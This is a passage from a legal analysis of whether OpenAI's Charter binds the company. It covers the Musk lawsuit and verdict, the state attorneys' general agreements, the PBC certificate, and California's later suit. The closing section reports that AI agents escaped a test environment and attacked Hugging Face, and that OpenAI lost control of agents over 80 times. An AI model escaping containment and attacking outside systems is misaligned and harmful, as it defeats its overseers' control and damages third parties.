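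In private notes after a meeting with Musk that November, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him".

In California, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it can be liable for fraud. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as evidence that this intention was missing. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had already given most of the money and had testified that he felt "swindled" by 2017. But he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, and the judge thought a jury should decide whether he had relied on the assurances.

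Anyone alleging that the Charter was a fraud would need evidence of this kind. Later conduct that contradicts a promise is rarely enough, because people are allowed to change their minds. Brockman's notes concern the nonprofit structure and predate the Charter by about five months.

### Why the claims against Microsoft shrank

Musk also accused Microsoft of interfering with his contract with OpenAI. That claim required a valid contract, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers had made him choose between claiming implied contract and unjust enrichment, and in October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. Microsoft pointed out in a footnote that this left no contract to interfere with, Musk's side conceded the point at the hearing, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim. She therefore never decided whether the founders had made a contract.

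She also dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim against Microsoft. Musk had given Microsoft nothing, and he conceded that he was using the same evidence and seeking the same relief as in his claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's breach.

The aiding claim against Microsoft survived, largely because of the company's documents. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought a jury could infer from this and other evidence that Microsoft knew of a breach of duty, if there was one.

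### The former employees

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in the case. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and described how its leaders had used the Charter and the nonprofit's control to recruit and retain staff. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew about OpenAI's practice of making departing employees promise never to disparage it.

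This is useful evidence that people inside OpenAI took the Charter seriously. But outsiders who file a brief in a case don't gain a claim of their own, and these outsiders probably had none. They had not donated money, so they could not sue as settlors. *Holt* allows others with a special interest to sue, but the court had in mind people like trustees, who are few and responsible for running the charity. A workforce of hundreds looks more like the general public, which the court wanted to keep from suing.

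Fraud would be a more promising claim. Gonzalez Rogers cited *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) for the rule on insincere promises. Lazar had left a job in New York for one in Los Angeles because his new employer lied about his prospects there, and the California Supreme Court let him sue. A researcher who turned down a better offer in 2019 because of the Charter could try the same argument, though she could win only money. She would have to prove that OpenAI did not mean what it had published and that she lost by joining, which would be harder to prove if her equity had since made her rich.

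According to Law360, Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence at trial on AI safety, the Charter's main subject, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

### Too late

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous decision on 18 May.

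Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw's article on the verdict. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. He said he realised only after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which became public in January 2023, because OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him how much it had moved out of the nonprofit.

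OpenAI's timeline was hard to rebut. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which made it difficult to claim that he suspected nothing for another two years.

The jurors found that each claim was filed too late, so under the verdict form's instructions they were to skip the remaining questions, according to Exlitem. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She immediately accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the trust claim.

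Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that it was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt has a point, since the jurors had to reject Musk's account of what he knew and when. But they made no finding on whether a trust existed, what its terms were or whether OpenAI broke them. They also didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

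The time limit would be less of an obstacle to some claims about the Charter. If OpenAI refused to help a qualifying rival in 2027, that would be a new breach, and the time limit would run from then. But a claim over the 2019 creation of the capped-profit company would be as late as Musk's was.

### What Musk could have won

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had reserved the decision on remedies for herself, and the hearing on them had barely started when the verdict came in. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had spent about an hour explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. In April Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, as one would expect in a trust case, where the money belongs to the charitable purpose, not the donor. He also wanted Altman off the board. Before trial, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that she had authority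 to grant the relief he requested (Atkins 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*).

A court can return misused money to a charity or remove a director who misused it, and perhaps undo a transaction. None of these remedies would have made OpenAI follow the Charter. The court would have had no list of Charter duties to enforce, because Musk had not asked for one.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had promised a short written ruling, but when she split the case she postponed a second group of claims, mostly about competition law, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. A party usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim or entered a separate judgment on part of the case, so the postponed claims could delay his appeal.

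Fortune (2026) reported that she has also suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

The ruling on donors could also come up on appeal. Federal appeals courts must confirm that a plaintiff had constitutional standing before they consider anything else, so the judges may need to examine Musk's use of intermediaries even if nobody wants to reargue it. Until a higher court takes up the question, the decision that a donor may sue is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, which other judges can follow but don't have to.

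## The attorneys general and the Charter since October 2025

State attorneys general face fewer obstacles than Musk did. They can sue over a charity's purpose without having donated to it, and California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, compared with the three Musk had. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their stronger legal position to obtain written commitments from OpenAI, one of which concerns the Charter.

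### Why state officials supervise charities

A charity's assets serve a purpose instead of an owner, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to oversee those assets, so the state does. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* accuses OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets and cites two California decisions. Under *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a charity must devote all its assets to charitable purposes, and under *People v. Orange County Charitable Services* (1999), the attorney general must make sure that it does.

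California's supervision law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, which allowed its attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review OpenAI, a Delaware corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI incorporated there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Representing them is one of her many duties.

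The recapitalization narrowed the attorneys general's oversight of OpenAI. Until then, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so officials supervising its directors could question almost any decision. Now the PBC has its own board. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the PBC's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can block model releases. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the attorneys general can still intervene over how the Foundation uses those powers, for instance if it keeps PBC directors who undermine the mission.

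That depends on the Foundation's directors being willing to overrule the PBC's directors, who are mostly the same people. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who are not also on the PBC's board: the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

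### Follow the Charter, or only post it?

Bonta set out his terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025. Paragraph 4 has one sentence on the Charter. It states that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

This sentence plainly requires only publication. The rest is a description that seems to come from OpenAI's website, where the Charter page opens by stating that the Charter "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Elsewhere, the memorandum uses explicit language to impose duties. The Foundation's directors "shall" act in support of the mission, and the PBC "will be contractually obligated" to give the Foundation services and resources. The memorandum does not state that the PBC shall comply with the Charter.

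There is a decent argument the other way. The numbered paragraphs follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and courts try to give every part of an agreement some effect. If the PBC only had to keep a web page online, the words about principles it "will use" would add nothing. The paragraphs also come under the heading "Representations", and Bonta relied on them when he agreed not to object to the recapitalization. If the PBC published the Charter while privately ignoring it, that representation would be false.

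Paragraph 4 probably requires the PBC to do more than publish the Charter on its website, but not much more. A duty to use principles to carry out a mission is looser than a duty to perform each commitment. Directors who briefly considered the merge-and-assist commitment and decided that the rival was not "value-aligned" could say they had used the principle, and the clause's vagueness would help them.

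### Which version of the Charter?

Paragraph 4 identifies the Charter by its web address, without a date or an attached copy. Either OpenAI must keep the 2018 text at that address, or "the Charter" means whatever text OpenAI posts there.

The drafters identified other documents more precisely, citing the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified" in its certificate and the safety committee's powers under a board resolution of 15 September 2024. This suggests that nobody was very worried about fixing the Charter's wording. Still, Bonta relied on the page as it stood when he signed, and a judge would be unlikely to accept a blank page or a completely different text as performance. Small edits are probably safe, but deleting the merge-and-assist commitment would be much riskier.

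OpenAI would not have to notify anyone before changing the Charter. The memorandum lists the changes that need the Foundation's written approval and those that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general, but the Charter is on neither list.

| Change | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC's mission | Required | Required |
| Merger or sale of the PBC | Required | Required if control changes |
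| The Foundation's right to appoint PBC directors | Required | Required |
| The PBC's corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Moving a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |
| The wording of the Charter | Not listed | Not listed |

Keeping the Charter's most demanding promise, merge-and-assist, could require more formal steps than dropping it. If OpenAI honoured the promise by merging with a rival, it would need the Foundation's approval and would probably have to notify Bonta.

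### Enforcing the memorandum

The memorandum's named parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation. Paragraph 4 concerns what the PBC will do, but the PBC is not a party, so Bonta's most natural claim would be that the Foundation failed to make its subsidiary comply. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear the dispute. Bonta signed on behalf of the people of California, so he can sue for them, but the memorandum gives no member of the public a right to sue.

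Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to release it without any third party's approval. The same rule prevents Bonta from rewriting the agreement alone, though a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, quoted by the Economic Security Project, wants him to "revisit his agreement". He could argue that OpenAI gave him incomplete information, since his promise not to object depended on having all the material facts.

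The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could easily order OpenAI to restore a deleted page, but an order to "use" the Charter's principles would be hard to write and even harder to supervise. Unwinding the recapitalization would be the most drastic response, and it becomes less realistic as more investors buy shares in the PBC.

### Delaware's version

Jennings's office described the commitment in stronger terms. According to its press release, the PBC will have the same mission as the nonprofit, and this "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter. The commitment described there is to use the principles, not to publish them.

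Jennings set out her conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and the commitment itself is in paragraph 3 of that document, not in the press release. In a September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) pairs that paragraph with California's paragraph 4 and summarises both as a duty to publish. The two states may therefore have obtained much the same commitment, though the press release would still be useful evidence of what Jennings thought she was getting.

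Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement quotes a Delaware official who told the Financial Times that "the charter" had mattered to the state attorney general's office and was "one of the key concessions" it had won. Not For Private Gain interprets this as a reference to the OpenAI Charter, but the official may have meant the PBC's new certificate of incorporation, which was also a significant concession.

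The same statement concludes that OpenAI has "re-committed" to merge-and-assist. It then concedes that the commitment would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the PBC legally, and that it isn't there. These positions are compatible because OpenAI repeated its promise to two officials who can challenge it if it goes back on it, but did not put the promise in the document that governs the PBC's directors. The concession may go a little too far, because a company can also bind itself by contract, though the contract would need a clearer promise than the one in paragraph 4.

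### What the PBC's certificate requires

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's certificate names the mission as that benefit. On safety and security issues, the certificate instead requires directors to consider only the mission, so they may not take into account what a decision would cost shareholders.

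The Charter's best-known sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," is not in a legal document of this kind. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's commitment to humanity's long-term benefit, but that commitment comes from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, while OpenAI's sentence comes from the Charter page.

The mission-only rule could still help someone who wanted OpenAI to honour merge-and-assist. The clause is in the Charter's section on long-term safety, and OpenAI presented it as a safeguard against racing. If continuing to race is a safety issue, directors who refused to stop competing in order to protect shareholders from losses would breach the certificate. This is probably the best legal argument for the clause, because it works even if the Charter is not binding.

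It has two weaknesses. First, the rule restricts the directors' reasons but not their conclusions, so a board could keep competing if it honestly believed humanity was safer with OpenAI in the lead. Second, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers. OpenAI could reply that abandoning its main business is a commercial decision, whatever the effect on safety.

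The rule seems to have some practical effect. Kolter testified in Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Investors also cannot easily punish directors who take the mission seriously. They can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, the holders of roughly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote in favour.

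### Which shareholders could sue

Under section 367 of the same law, shareholders who want to enforce the balancing requirement must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so 2% was worth about $10 billion, and very few people could bring that case.

For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would lower the shareholding needed to sue over the mission from billions of dollars to an amount that one former employee might own, although many critics see a listing as a threat to the mission.

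Such a suit would be hard to win. Delaware courts must accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and made a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public benefit. The suit would be about the benefit named in the certificate, so the Charter would again be only evidence of what that benefit means.

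A shareholder who accused directors of breaking the mission-only rule might not have to meet the threshold in Section 367. That section covers suits over how directors balance competing interests, and on safety issues OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. OpenAI would surely dispute this reading.

### A second set of principles

On 26 April 2026, the day before Musk's trial opened, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which lists five principles that "guide our work": democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post does not mention the Charter or include a merge-and-assist commitment. In the nearest passage, Altman predicts periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That might mean a joint pause, but not a commitment to help a rival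 finish first.

OpenAI (2026) repeated in its public policy agenda of 3 June that these five principles guide its work. Three weeks later, the Charter page still included the merge-and-assist clause and described the Charter as the principles "we use". In September, Not For Private Gain found that the clause was still there and rated OpenAI compliant with paragraph 4, but noted that the company had given "little public indication" of how it regards the obligation. Neither OpenAI nor either attorney general appears to have said which document governs.

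The Charter has the better legal claim, because it is the one OpenAI named in its agreement with California. Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and OpenAI has not announced that it has withdrawn the Charter. For most purposes the company can follow both, but they conflict when a careful rival gets close to AGI, which may happen soon. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A rival a year behind would seem to meet the Charter's example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years, although OpenAI could answer that the rival would not reach AGI "before we do".

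Bonta could ask senior PBC staff about the Charter, because the memorandum requires them to be available to meet his office every quarter. The PBC must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain how OpenAI would carry out merge-and-assist. OpenAI had not published that report by September 2026.

### California sues

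On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

The memorandum names this court for disputes, but Bonta did not sue for breach of the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Its opening paragraphs discuss OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but do not mention the Charter or the memorandum. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with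 its own internal policies".

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance provisions protect rights that a community shares. Both laws let Bonta sue the PBC without first proving that paragraph 4 or any other part of the memorandum imposes a duty on it.

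Bonta is asking the court for orders to end the practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, so the orders and the profits probably matter more. Florida's Attorney General has also sued both OpenAI entities under the state's deceptive practices law.

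OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to its technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's response is a reasonable answer to the charge of recklessness, since rivals' models have also broken into outside systems, but it does little to answer the charge of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

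### The Charter as a misleading statement

Unlike a contract claim, which alleges a broken promise, a deception claim alleges that what a company told people differed from the truth at the time, so it requires no bargain or signature. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on it. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property.

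The statement doesn't have to be an advertisement, either. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a claim proceed over press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

Only some of the Charter's sentences would support such a claim. A judge would probably treat "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" as too vague to be false. The merge-and-assist commitment concerns future conduct, so an attorney general would need evidence of insincerity like that Musk found in Brockman's notes. A record that executives had decided never to stop competing with a rival, but left the Charter online, would be one example.

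The line at the top of the page, which says the Charter describes "the principles we use", is easier to challenge because it is a claim about what OpenAI does now. An attorney general could compare that claim with Altman's five principles. OpenAI could reply that Altman's principles are compatible with the Charter's, and that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of the Charter.

If the attorney general won, a court would normally order OpenAI to stop misleading people. Most companies could comply by deleting the page, but OpenAI could not easily do so because paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter. It could add a note that it no longer follows merge-and-assist, but then it would have to explain to Bonta why it had told him that the PBC "will use" these principles.
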